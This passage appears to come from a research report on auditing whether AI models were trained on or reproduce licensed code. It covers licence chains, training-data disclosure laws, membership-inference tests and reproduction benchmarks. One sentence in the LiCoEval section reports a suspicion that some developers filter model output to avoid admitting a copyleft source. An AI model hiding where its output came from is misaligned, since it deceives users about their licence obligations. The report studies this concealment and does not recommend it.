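The text of a work's licence may disappear as others reuse the work, even when the original is clearly licensed. Jewitt and colleagues studied this in 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset to a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. The chains included 3,338 datasets and 6,664 models from Hugging Face, and 28,516 applications from GitHub. In 28,724 chains, all three parts had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label.

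The researchers counted a licence text as complete if ScanCode matched at least 90% of it, and also looked for a copyright notice.

| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with a permissive label | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| Complete licence text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Copyright notice | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

The method exaggerates how much applications differ from datasets and models. The researchers took Hugging Face labels from a field that the owner fills in, but took GitHub labels from the files themselves, so an application counted as permissive only if ScanCode had already found a licence there. In the full sample, which allows a fairer comparison, 96.5% of datasets and 93.4% of models had no licence file, compared with 39.8% of applications. The gap is still large, and Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the sites' designs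 contribute to it, because GitHub presents a project as a set of files while Hugging Face gives prominence to a description page.

For the few datasets and models that had both a full licence text and a notice, they then searched for the same notice in the next part of the chain. The search ignored capitalisation and punctuation but otherwise required identical wording.

| Step | Cases checked | Notice kept |
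|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 58 | 16 (27.59%) |
| Model to application | 2,104 | 121 (5.75%) |
| Dataset or model to application, any notice | 2,227 | 142 (6.38%) |
| Dataset and model to application, both notices | 27 | 12 (44.44%) |

These rates show how rarely attribution survives, but a missing notice is not always a breach. The researchers identified applications by finding Python code that loads a model by name. An application that downloads the model only when it runs may have no copy of it in its repository, and the MIT licence requires a notice only in copies. It is also unsettled whether a trained model counts as a copy of its dataset.

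The audit could follow only documented chains, and the training datasets are named for just 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face. It also left out Creative Commons licences, which people often use for content and data rather than software, so it may not represent text corpora well. In a check of 1,089 repositories, the file search missed every licence in 6.4% of them and some licences in another 25%.

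### Dating and counting copies

An auditor tracing code can look for the earliest commit that contains a file. Web pages seldom have a public history, so the closest substitute is often an archive such as the Wayback Machine. The first archived copy proves that a page existed when it was captured, but the author may have published it years earlier. Wikis do have a public history because they save every revision, though the Common Pile keeps only the latest version of each Wikimedia page.

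Duplicates also arise differently in code and web text. About nine in ten files downloaded for The Stack were exact copies of others, partly because programmers fork projects and copy whole libraries into their own. These copies can have different owners and licence labels. On the web, many duplicates come from crawling the same address repeatedly, which does not usually change the owner or licence. The 52 snapshots yielded about 260 million documents for the Common Pile, but the corpus lists only 51 million before its final filtering. Kandpal and colleagues found considerable duplication between snapshots, which probably explains much of the drop.

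Other websites republish articles, and deduplication can then remove the original, just as it can with code. The Common Pile removes near-duplicates across all its sources before training. *MixtureVitae* deliberately does not deduplicate across sources, citing evidence that doing so can make models trained on web text worse. This also lets auditors compare similar versions from different sources.

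### How far the task decides the wording

Two people describing the same event rarely write the same 50 words in the same order. A long exact match in text is therefore strong evidence of a shared source, unless it is a quotation, a legal notice or other standard wording. Programmers have less freedom, because the programming language fixes the syntax and the libraries fix many of the names.

In a scan reported in *MixtureVitae*, programming tests overlapped with far more documents than mathematics or science tests did, which is some evidence that tracing code differs from tracing web text. The scan searched 346 million documents for overlaps with the questions in standard AI tests. After removing common words such as "the", it counted a document only if it shared at least three runs of 13 words with a test. Two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, overlapped with 341,554 and 303,558 documents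 respectively. GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, overlapped with 230, and the science test ARC with 17.

The makers suggest that large code collections naturally contain solutions to common programming problems. Some matches could also be copies of the tests, which the scan cannot distinguish from independent solutions. Even so, a run length that suits prose may produce far more matches in code.

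A detector can safely ignore names in code, but not in text. If a programmer consistently renames the variables in a function, it still does the same thing, so the detector can replace every name with a general symbol. In an article, though, replacing "Paris" with "London" changes the claims. A text detector that ignored all names could treat two weather reports about different cities as identical.

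Text detectors can still ignore capitals, spacing and some common words. Paraphrase is harder to detect because it keeps the meaning but changes the words and their order. Like a type 4 clone, a paraphrased passage may share no long run of text with its source, and someone else could have expressed the same idea independently.

### How OLMoTrace matches output to training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that relies on exact text being distinctive. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose makers publish all the training data. For the largest model it supports, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

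Reading all the training data for each response would take far too long, so the tool uses an index that sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, much like a dictionary. Looking up a passage then takes about 40 steps. If the whole passage is not there, its longest match must be next to where the passage would have been, so the tool does not have to search separately for each shorter version.

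For each response, OLMoTrace does the following:

1. Starting from each token, find the longest run that also appears in the training data. A run can include a full stop or line break only at its end.
2. Discard runs that lie inside longer ones, then keep the least likely runs, about one for every 20 tokens in the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
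4. Merge overlapping runs and rank the documents by how well their words match the user's question and the response.

The tool measures how unlikely a run is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. Four tokens that each make up 1% of the training data give 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. Two rarer tokens that each occur once in 100,000 tokens give one in 10 billion, so the tool would rank the shorter run higher. In a test on 98 conversations, the tool took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the runs and documents for a response of about 458 tokens.

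A document that exactly matches a model's output may not be a useful source. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated 63.3% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the conversation, and 55.1% of the top five. These ratings measured whether the topics matched, not whether the model had learned the wording from that document. In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction. Fan fiction borrows from earlier works, so the phrase may well have come from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matched documents as causes of the output or as citations for it.

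The tool's design also makes it less suited to tracing code. Since a run must end at a line break, even an exact copy of Mara's 20-line function would show up as many separate matches. The longest match in the five-line core would be `total = total * 60 + int(part)`, which has ten tokens if each name, number and symbol counts as one. In the type 2 version, with all the names changed, the longest match would be five tokens. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, exact matching is inadequate for generated code because it is very sensitive to small changes, and models often adapt code to its new context.

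The limit of ten documents can also cause a licence audit to miss the original source. If 500 training documents contained the same line from Mara's function, a random choice of ten would include her own file only 2% of the time. The ranking would not correct this, because it does not depend on who published the line first or under which licence.

### Which code-tracing methods work on text

Some code-tracing methods need only a sequence of characters or words, while others depend on features that prose does not have.

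| Method | Does it work on web text? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Winnowing | Yes | It finds shared passages in any sequence of characters |
| Near-duplicate search with MinHash | Yes, for whole pages | Menus and adverts must be removed first |
| Hashing whole files | Only for identical documents | A new date or menu item changes the hash |
| Finding the earliest commit | Rarely | Few pages have a public revision history |
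| Scanning for licence texts | Partly | It finds standard wording but cannot tell what the licence covers |
| Replacing names with symbols | No | Names are part of what the text means |
| Comparing program structure, as JPlag does | No | Prose has no loops or function calls to compare |

A Stack Overflow answer contains both prose and code, so an auditor should separate them. An exact search suits Jonas's explanation, because a long match would be distinctive. His code needs a method that can detect copies with renamed variables, and after finding a match, the auditor still has to find Mara's repository and its GPL licence.

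## Auditing models whose training code is not published

The matching methods described so far all compare two texts. An auditor can fingerprint Mara's function, but without the training corpus they have nothing to compare the fingerprint with. They can partly make up for this with the descriptions of training data that laws in the EU and California require from developers, and with membership inference, a statistical test that estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given file was in its corpus.

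### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. It makes them adopt a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Open-source models need a summary too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a different level of detail for each kind of source:

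| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
| Websites the developer crawled | Crawler names, dates and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Data licensed commercially from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |

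A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. The developer could then use a separate collection of 283 billion tokens of code, the amount in *Common Corpus*, without naming it.

The list of websites is also too coarse for code because it gives only domains. Mara's repository, Lin's project and millions of others would share one entry, github.com. The European Commission decided that listing individual works would go beyond a summary, and it wanted to protect trade secrets. It recommends but does not require that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, will check the summaries but not whether a developer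 used a particular work.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though models placed on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It did not delay enforcement against general-purpose models. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL confirms that the AI Office has had full powers to investigate and enforce since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

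The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission's questions covered copyright compliance as well as safety.

### What California requires

California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 that people in the state can use. Its current text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets that covers twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether any of the data is under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. None of the twelve requires the developer to name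 repositories, files or open-source licences.

How finely a developer must divide its sources is disputed. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that legislators dropped a requirement to describe each dataset and adopted the high-level summary instead. But it argues that one summary covering all datasets may defeat the law's purpose, because readers could not tell who supplied which dataset. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes its sources collectively, in broad groups such as publicly available data and data from partners.

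xAI has challenged California's AB 2013, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. Meanwhile, developers must keep publishing summaries of their training data. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

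### A summary for a coding model

Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) covers a model built mainly for programming. It follows the EU template and also answers several of California's questions. Microsoft lists "GitHub public repositories", Wikipedia and Common Crawl under large public datasets. It also mentions pull requests (proposed changes to a project), commit histories and notebooks, and says it collected data as late as July 2026.

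In the template, developers are supposed to link to each large dataset and, if they used only part of one, explain in general terms how they chose that part. A developer that filtered code by licence would report it there. Microsoft's entry for GitHub has no link and no selection method, so a reader cannot tell whether the company excluded GPL repositories. For crawled websites, Microsoft describes types of site, such as "technical Q&A and developer communities", without naming any. The crawled sites may include Stack Overflow, and therefore Jonas's answer.

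The table compares this summary with a list of file identifiers like the one BigCode published for The Stack v2.

| Audit question | Microsoft's summary | List of file identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a match? | Only shows that public GitHub code was used | Finds exact copies of files; an auditor can retrieve the files and search them for snippets |
| Did someone copy it? | No evidence | An auditor can compare the files and their histories |
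| Who published it first? | No evidence | An archive can give the earliest known commit |
| On what terms? | Only says that some data is under copyright | An auditor can check the licence of the earliest known copy |

A reader therefore cannot answer any of the four questions for code from Microsoft's summary, but its dates can rule some code out. If Mara had first published her function in September 2026, it could not have been in data collected by July. Broad disclosures can also show that a general claim is false. Microsoft had said that it trained its MAI models only on "commercially licensed data", but its technical paper listed Common Crawl as a source, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data*.

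Other developers disclose even less about code. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and lists source code only as a type of content. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries by early December 2026. The researchers could find none for another 46 models that appeared to need one. The tracker grades summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. Microsoft's received a C+ and a C, and OpenAI's a C+ and a D+. A summary from the French company Pleias received an A+ for both, so the template allows much fuller answers.

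In August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had listed the websites it crawled. Most developers using Common Crawl had not said which version they used, although each version contains different pages.

If a developer published its file identifiers, a rival could use them to download the same public files and rebuild that part of the corpus. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tip off competitors. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the list private and letting programmers check the hashes of their own files against it, but neither law requires such a service.

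### How membership inference works

A language model gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities for the texts in the corpus. A file from the corpus should therefore be less surprising to the model than a comparable file that it has never seen. The basic test averages the logarithms of the probabilities over all *N* tokens in the file:

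score = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

Scores closer to zero mean the text was easier to predict. If Mara's function scores −0.80, that means little by itself, because simple code is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it. But if comparable unseen functions average −1.10, her score is some evidence that the function was in the corpus. The auditor then has to choose a threshold above which a function counts as seen.

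ReCaLL, a newer method, scores each function once by itself and once after a prefix of unseen code, then subtracts the second score from the first. Recent code in the prefix tends to make other unseen recent code easier to predict. It helps less with a function from the corpus, and may disrupt a sequence the model has learned. The scores below are invented.

| | Alone | After the prefix | Difference |
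|---|---|---|---|
| Function from the corpus | −0.80 | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| Unseen function | −1.10 | −0.95 | −0.15 |

A larger difference suggests that the function was in the corpus. Both tests need the model's probabilities for a text that the auditor supplies, so an outsider cannot run them if the developer releases neither the model nor those probabilities.

### CodeSnitch

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, built a collection of 9,600 functions called CodeSnitch to measure how well such tests work on code. It has 1,600 seen and 1,600 unseen functions for each of three languages, Python, Java and C++. The seen functions came from The Stack and the corpus used to train the DeepSeek-Coder models. The unseen ones came from popular GitHub repositories and commits dating from 2024 or later, which the researchers considered too recent to be in the models'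 training data.

The researchers tried nine methods on eight models from the StarCoder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder families. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen function scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On Python, ReCaLL averaged 0.796 and the basic test averaged 0.612. The other seven methods, including two designed for code, scored between about 0.51 and 0.61.

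An AUC of 0.796 is still too low to accuse a developer on the basis of one function. ReCaLL found 28.1% of the functions that were in the corpus at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen functions. If an auditor tested 1,000 functions and 100 of them were in the corpus, the test would correctly flag about 28 but also flag 45 of the 900 unseen ones, so most of the 73 positive results would be wrong.

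Short functions are harder still for most of the methods. On StarCoder2-7B, the basic test scored 0.536 for functions of 100 to 200 tokens and 0.615 for those of 200 to 300. Mara's 20 lines would probably fall into the shorter group.

Li and colleagues also edited the seen functions to imitate different types of clone, leaving the unseen ones unchanged. This matters when an auditor tests Mara's original but the corpus contains only an edited copy. The results below are AUCs for StarCoder2-7B on Python.

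| Change to the seen functions | Basic test | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.830 |
| New formatting (type 1) | 0.600 | 0.839 |
| Names replaced with synonyms (type 2) | 0.548 | 0.811 |
| About 10% of lines changed (type 3) | 0.517 | 0.766 |
| About half of lines changed (type 3) | 0.483 | 0.730 |
| New names and about 20% of lines changed | 0.466 | 0.699 |

In the last two rows, the basic test did worse than guessing because the edits made the seen functions look stranger than the unseen ones. Editing both groups alike gave a fairer comparison. The basic test then stayed fairly stable when only formatting or names changed, but ReCaLL still fell from 0.786 to 0.711 when names and lines both changed.

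The researchers tried to undo the edits by having another model rewrite each function in a conventional style before the test. Across three models, this raised ReCaLL's average AUC from 0.508 to 0.636 on functions with new names and changed lines, but lowered it from 0.796 to 0.757 on unedited functions. An auditor who doesn't know whether the corpus contains an edited copy cannot tell in advance whether the rewriting will help.

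### When familiar code was never in the corpus

Common idioms can make a function look familiar. In a Python loop, `in` almost always follows `for` and a variable name, so a model can predict it without having seen the file. A model can also predict boilerplate this way, such as the `equals` methods that dominated the Stack Overflow matches. Some rarer tokens are also poor evidence. Li and colleagues found that models give low probabilities to new variable names in both seen and unseen functions, which probably weakens methods that use only the least likely tokens.

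A function in a repository created in 2024 may be a copy of much older code, so some functions labelled "unseen" may have been in the training data. Li and colleagues removed exact overlaps and found no duplicates in a further check, but they acknowledge that edited copies could remain. The "seen" labels are also uncertain for the two CodeLlama models, because no public documentation shows that they trained on the corpora from which the seen functions came. Yet the basic test separated seen from unseen functions better for both CodeLlama models than for any of the other six. Those models may have trained on other copies of the same functions, or the test may have picked up a difference unrelated to training.

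The most obvious such difference is the date. All the unseen functions came from newer repositories or commits, where programmers use newer libraries and names. Li and colleagues measured the effect by keeping the same 600 seen functions and replacing the 600 unseen ones with more recent code:

| Unseen functions | Basic test | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 0.578 | 0.786 |
| Late 2025 | 0.629 | 0.679 |
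| 2026 | 0.738 | 0.730 |

The basic test's score rose from 0.578 to 0.738 because the newer functions were harder to predict. The models and the seen functions were the same each time, so the rise can't reflect better detection of training data. ReCaLL's scores also changed with the date, but in no consistent direction. Its prefixes came from the same recent period as the original unseen functions, so they may have helped it detect the period as well as the training data.

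For a real audit, Mara would need comparison functions of the same age and style as her own. Private code she wrote in the same year would be better than recent code from GitHub, provided no copy had ever become public, but one programmer may not have enough of it for a reliable comparison.

### The Poisoned Chalice competition

*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tried to remove these clues. Competitors had to decide whether whole files in Go, Java, Python, Ruby and Rust had been part of a model's training data. The files the model had seen came from a subset of The Stack v2, and the unseen ones came from The Heap, a dataset whose makers had checked it for exact and near-duplicates of files in The Stack v2.

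The organisers then trained a simple classifier to separate the groups by the words in each file, and kept only the files it got wrong. A method that relied on a new library's name would therefore do badly. The organisers released two StarCoder2 models for development and kept Mellum-4B for the final test.

Only two teams' methods appear in the report. The winner, SERSEM, gives less weight to predictable syntax and more to comments, long names, text strings and unusual formatting. It also uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output.

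| Method | AUC on StarCoder2-3B | AUC on Mellum-4B |
|---|---|---|
| SERSEM | 0.773 | 0.753 |
| The other team's method and three standard tests | 0.563–0.597 | 0.568–0.613 |

SERSEM's result on Mellum-4B is better evidence of a real training signal than a high score on CodeSnitch, because the competition's files were harder to separate by their words and the competitors had not worked with the model. The result can't be compared directly with ReCaLL's 0.796, since the competition used whole files and selected the hardest ones.

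SERSEM has two drawbacks for licence audits. It needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders lack when a developer offers only an online service. It also relies partly on comments and names, which a copier can easily change, and the competition did not test edited copies. Katzy and colleagues add that an auditor who wants to be almost certain about each positive result must set a strict threshold and will miss most of the files the model was trained on.

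### What a positive result would establish

Even a perfect test would show only that the model had trained on the function or something very close to it. The basic score depends only on the text, so if Mara's repository, Jonas's answer and Lin's project contain the same 20 lines, those lines have the same score whichever copy was in the corpus. A developer could truthfully say that it never downloaded Mara's repository and still have trained on her function.

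An auditor could look for the source by also testing the text around the function. If Lin's whole file scored much higher than comparable unseen files and Mara's did not, Lin's copy would be the more likely source. But standard licence notices at the top would add little evidence, and tests on the rest of each file would be subject to the same errors as tests on the function.

An auditor who identified the copy would still not know what permission the developer relied on. The developer may have trusted Lin's MIT label, or ignored licences and relied on fair use. In the EU, it may have relied on the exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works for analysis unless the owner has reserved that right. To find out, the auditor would need the developer's records, including those showing the repository it downloaded, the licence it recorded and the filter it applied.

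## Tests of how often models reproduce licensed code

Anyone who can prompt a model can test whether it reproduces known code, even if the developer keeps the training corpus and the model's probabilities secret. The tester takes a function with a known licence, gives the model the function's opening lines and compares its output with the original. Published results range from 0% to 99%, largely because researchers counted different things.

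### CodeIPPrompt

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2023) described the first automated test of this kind in *CODEIPPROMPT*. They collected about 4.1 million GitHub repositories under 34 licences and turned functions from them into roughly 179,000 prompts in five programming languages. Each prompt contained only a function's signature (the line with its name and inputs) and its comment, about 13 tokens on average. For Mara's function, the prompt might be the comment "clock time to seconds" followed by `def seconds(text):`.

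The researchers sampled from these prompts and had ten models write ten versions of each function. They removed the prompt from the output and found the most similar passage in the original file. They then scored the pair with JPlag and a second plagiarism detector, Dolos, which compares fingerprints of the program's syntax tree. They kept the higher of the two scores for each version, then the highest among the ten versions.

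A score above 0.5 counted as potential plagiarism. This threshold was based on the judgments of nine programmers, who each compared 200 pairs of programs. At a threshold of about 0.5, the programmers had judged more than 90% of the flagged pairs similar, and more than 90% of all the pairs they judged similar were flagged. They were judging similarity, so a score above 0.5 does not rule out that a model wrote the code independently.

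For the final results, the researchers drew 50 generations at random, checked whether at least one scored above 0.5, and repeated this 1,000 times.

| Model | Average highest score in 50 draws | Chance of at least one score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.64 | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 0.67 | 65% |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.62 | 64% |
| Codex | 0.64 | 75% |
| CodeParrot-1.5B | 0.99 | 99% |
| CodeT5-large | 0.11 | 4% |

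CodeT5-large had the lowest score because much of its output was meaningless, so a low reproduction rate is reassuring only if the model can also write working code.

### How repeated attempts raise the rate

If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of producing a match, the chance of at least one match in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rate therefore rises quickly when researchers keep only the highest score:

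| Chance per attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% |

By the same formula, GPT-4's 61% corresponds to a chance of about 1.9% per draw. If each draw was the best of ten versions, the chance for a single version would be about 0.2%.

Yu and colleagues tested Copilot and Codex with 1 to 1,000 draws. The chance of a match rose with the number of draws and passed 90% for both models within 100 draws. They chose to use 50 because the models' results were similar with very few or very many draws. The 61% for GPT-4 therefore depends on using 50 draws and does not mean that 61% of its answers resembled licensed code.

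Attempts at the same prompt are not really independent, so the actual increase is usually smaller than the formula gives. Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, reported both an average and a maximum. They took 7,347 Java methods from 146 popular repositories, nearly all under copyleft licences, and asked GPT-4 Turbo for five versions of each. They treated a JPlag score above 0.7 as suspicious.

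| What the model received | Average of five above 0.7 | Best of five above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and description | 1.48% | 3.35% |
| The same, with randomness set to the minimum | 1.89% | 2.05% |
| Signature, description and the rest of the class | 9.73% | 19.50% |

At the normal randomness setting, taking the best of five versions more than doubled the rate. At the minimum setting, the versions differed less, so taking the best one added little.

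Including the rest of the original class in the prompt raised the rates about sixfold, a larger effect than that of the number of attempts. A programmer who has already accepted several copied methods may therefore receive more copied code from the same source. Telling the model not to copy any known implementation made no significant difference.

Neither study shows how many of its matches came from memory. One example from Colombo and colleagues is a method called `minimumBribes`, which prints "Too chaotic". The name and the message come from a popular programming exercise, so the model could have learned them from any of its many published solutions.

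Yu and colleagues ran a partial check by prompting CodeGen-2.7B with code from its own training data and from two other models' training data, after removing code that the datasets shared. The chance of a score above 0.5 in five draws was 98% for its own data and 33% and 26% for the others. The large gap is evidence of memorisation, but the scores for the other data show that a model can often pass the threshold without having trained on that dataset.

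### Striking similarity in LiCoEval

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, looked for a rule that code written independently would not meet. They borrowed the idea from copyright law, where a court can infer copying if two works are so strikingly similar that independent creation is not a plausible explanation. They set the rule as follows:

1. Take 10,000 Python functions from the public training data of a model called WizardCoder.
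2. Take another 10,000 from repositories with restrictive licences, keeping only functions with no close match in that training data.
3. Have WizardCoder write the body of every function once, with randomness set to the minimum.
4. Find a combination of features that occurs only for functions in the training data.

Text similarity alone did not work, because a few of the unseen functions also scored as high as 1. The final rule requires the original function to have more than ten lines in its body and a cyclomatic complexity above 3, meaning at least four independent paths through the code. The generated version must also score above 0.6 on at least one of three text-similarity measures and share at least one identical comment with the original.

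WizardCoder's output met this standard for 24 of the functions it had trained on and none of the unseen ones. The researchers repeated the test with 20,000 new functions and a second model, Poro-34B. All 33 matches came from the training data. Five developers and three software lawyers then compared the 33 pairs without knowing their origin, and on average ruled out independent creation for 32.

Finding no false matches among 10,000 functions is consistent with a true false-match rate of up to about 0.03%, or roughly one false match in the final benchmark's 4,187 prompts. That estimate may be too low for stronger models, since WizardCoder solved only 52.4% of HumanEval problems and a more capable model will match more originals by chance. However, skill is less likely to explain an identical comment.

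The rule will also miss real copies. If Mara wrote no comments inside her function, for example, an exact copy would not count. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose a strict rule and accept that it may miss many cases.

The benchmark's 4,187 Python functions come from files with a licence notice at the top. The researchers used World of Code to rank these files by how many projects contained them, and worked down from the most copied. Half of the selected functions come from files found in at least 54 projects, so a model had many chances to memorise them. The researchers gave each of 14 models one attempt per function. When a model's output was strikingly similar to the original, they asked the model for the licence.

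| Model | Strikingly similar | Right licence, permissive code | Right licence, copyleft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 (0.60%) | 82% of 22 | 0 of 3 |
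| Qwen2-7B | 20 (0.48%) | 95% of 20 | No cases |
| StarCoder2-15B | 13 (0.31%) | 23% of 13 | No cases |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | No cases | No cases |

The 14 models produced 435 strikingly similar results. Only 25 (6%) involved copyleft code, although copyleft functions made up 27% of the prompts. This may be because developers filtered copyleft code out of the training data, or because the permissive functions had been more widely copied. Xu and colleagues attribute StarCoder2's lack of copyleft cases to the licence filter in The Stack v2. But StarCoder2 had only 13 strikingly similar results. At a rate of 6%, fewer than one would be expected to involve copyleft code, so it could easily have had none by chance.

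### Whether the models knew the licences

The models gave the right licence for only two of the 25 copyleft cases, both from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues suspect that some developers filter the output to avoid admitting a copyleft source.

GPT-4o could have got almost exactly the same result by guessing. About 84% of the permissive functions in the benchmark are under Apache 2.0, so a model that always named that licence would be right for about 84% of permissive functions and no copyleft ones. The prompts could also include comments from the top of the file, where a licence notice normally appears. Some prompts were only two lines long, but any that included the notice would have given the model the answer.

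The benchmark combines reproduction and licence accuracy in one score:

LiCo = [(1 − *N*) + 2 × *A*ₚ + 4 × *A*꜀] / 7

Here *N* is the share of prompts with strikingly similar output, and *A*ₚ and *A*꜀ are the accuracies for permissive and copyleft licences. If a model goes from copying nothing to copying 2% of the functions and its accuracies stay the same, its combined score falls by only 0.003 points. If a model has no copyleft cases, its copyleft accuracy counts as perfect. The separate figures are therefore more useful for a licence audit than the combined score.

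### Tracing 135,000 generated fragments

Xu and colleagues compared each result only with the function behind the prompt, so their test would miss a copy of any other function. *Insights and Analysis of Open-source License Violation Risks in LLMs Generated Code* (2025) describes a wider search that used clone detection to trace 135,000 Python fragments from nine models to open-source repositories.

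| Prompt | Fragments longer than six lines | Share traced to open-source code |
|---|---|---|
| Description of what the code should do | 43,130 | 68.5% |
| Method signature | 65,900 | 60.9% |

CodeParrot and the CodeGen models had the highest shares and GPT-3.5 Turbo the lowest. These figures are far above LiCoEval's 2%, but they count clones, which may be similar without having been copied. Most of the candidate matches in the Stack Overflow study by Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues were boilerplate, and a search of many repositories for fragments of seven or more lines will probably find a lot of boilerplate too.

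The study also reports a risk of licence violation in 81.8% of the code files generated from descriptions. Users rarely ask for a licence header when they request a function, and 92.7% of those files had no licence statement, so much of this risk may be unattributed reuse rather than a conflict between licences.

In a smaller part of the study, the researchers collected 229 model-generated files that people had published on GitHub and traced code in 136 of them (59%) to open-source projects. Only 38 were type 1 or type 2 clones (exact or renamed copies), and 30 (13% of all the files) had a possible licence violation, compared with 81.8% in the laboratory test. These files are closer to ordinary use, but 229 are too few to represent GitHub, and programmers may have edited or discarded other output before publishing.

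### Memorised behaviour that text matching misses

A model can also memorise what a function does and reproduce it with different code. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, tested for this by running the code.

Identical results alone are no sign of memorisation, because any correct version of Mara's function turns 1:30:00 into 5,400. The researchers therefore compared two versions of each model, a target that had trained on the function and a reference from before that stage of training. A function counted as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

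- The target's version behaved like the original in at least 80% of the test runs.
- Its text similarity to the original was below 0.75.
- The reference's version did not reach 80%.

The study tested four open models on functions of 10 to 50 lines in five languages. Another model selected functions with distinctive logic, such as business rules, so a simple time conversion would probably not qualify. The prompt contained the function's signature and some of the preceding code, but no description of the function. For each function, a coding agent built a working environment, prepared ten inputs and compared return values, errors, changed files and other effects.

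The models had functionally memorised between 0.3% and 3.4% of the selected functions. The rate was 1.0% to 3.4% for the largest model, OLMo-3-32B, and 0.7% to 2.8% for the smaller model in the same family. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model wrote a differently structured function, with a text similarity of only 0.26, that gave the same result as the original in 80% of the runs. The reference model's version never did.

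For OLMo-3-32B, text matching missed 92.2% of the functions flagged by the test that runs the code. Of the functions that text matching did flag, 66.9% did not behave like the original, and many of these shared only boilerplate or part of the code with it. An auditor who used only one of the tests would therefore miss much of what the other finds.

Clone detectors might have found some of the copies that text matching missed. The text measure, BLEU, counts shared runs of up to four tokens, so renaming every variable can lower the score sharply. Some of the missed functions may be type 2 or type 3 clones.

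Running the code took two to five minutes per function on average, so Meeus and colleagues also tested whether a language model could judge if two functions were equivalent. The best judge found 68% of the functionally similar pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Text measures found 26% to 29% at the same false-positive rate. In the Python set used for this comparison, 1.97% of pairs were functionally similar. In 10,000 pairs from that set, the judge would correctly flag about 134 and wrongly flag 98, so a person would still need to check the results.

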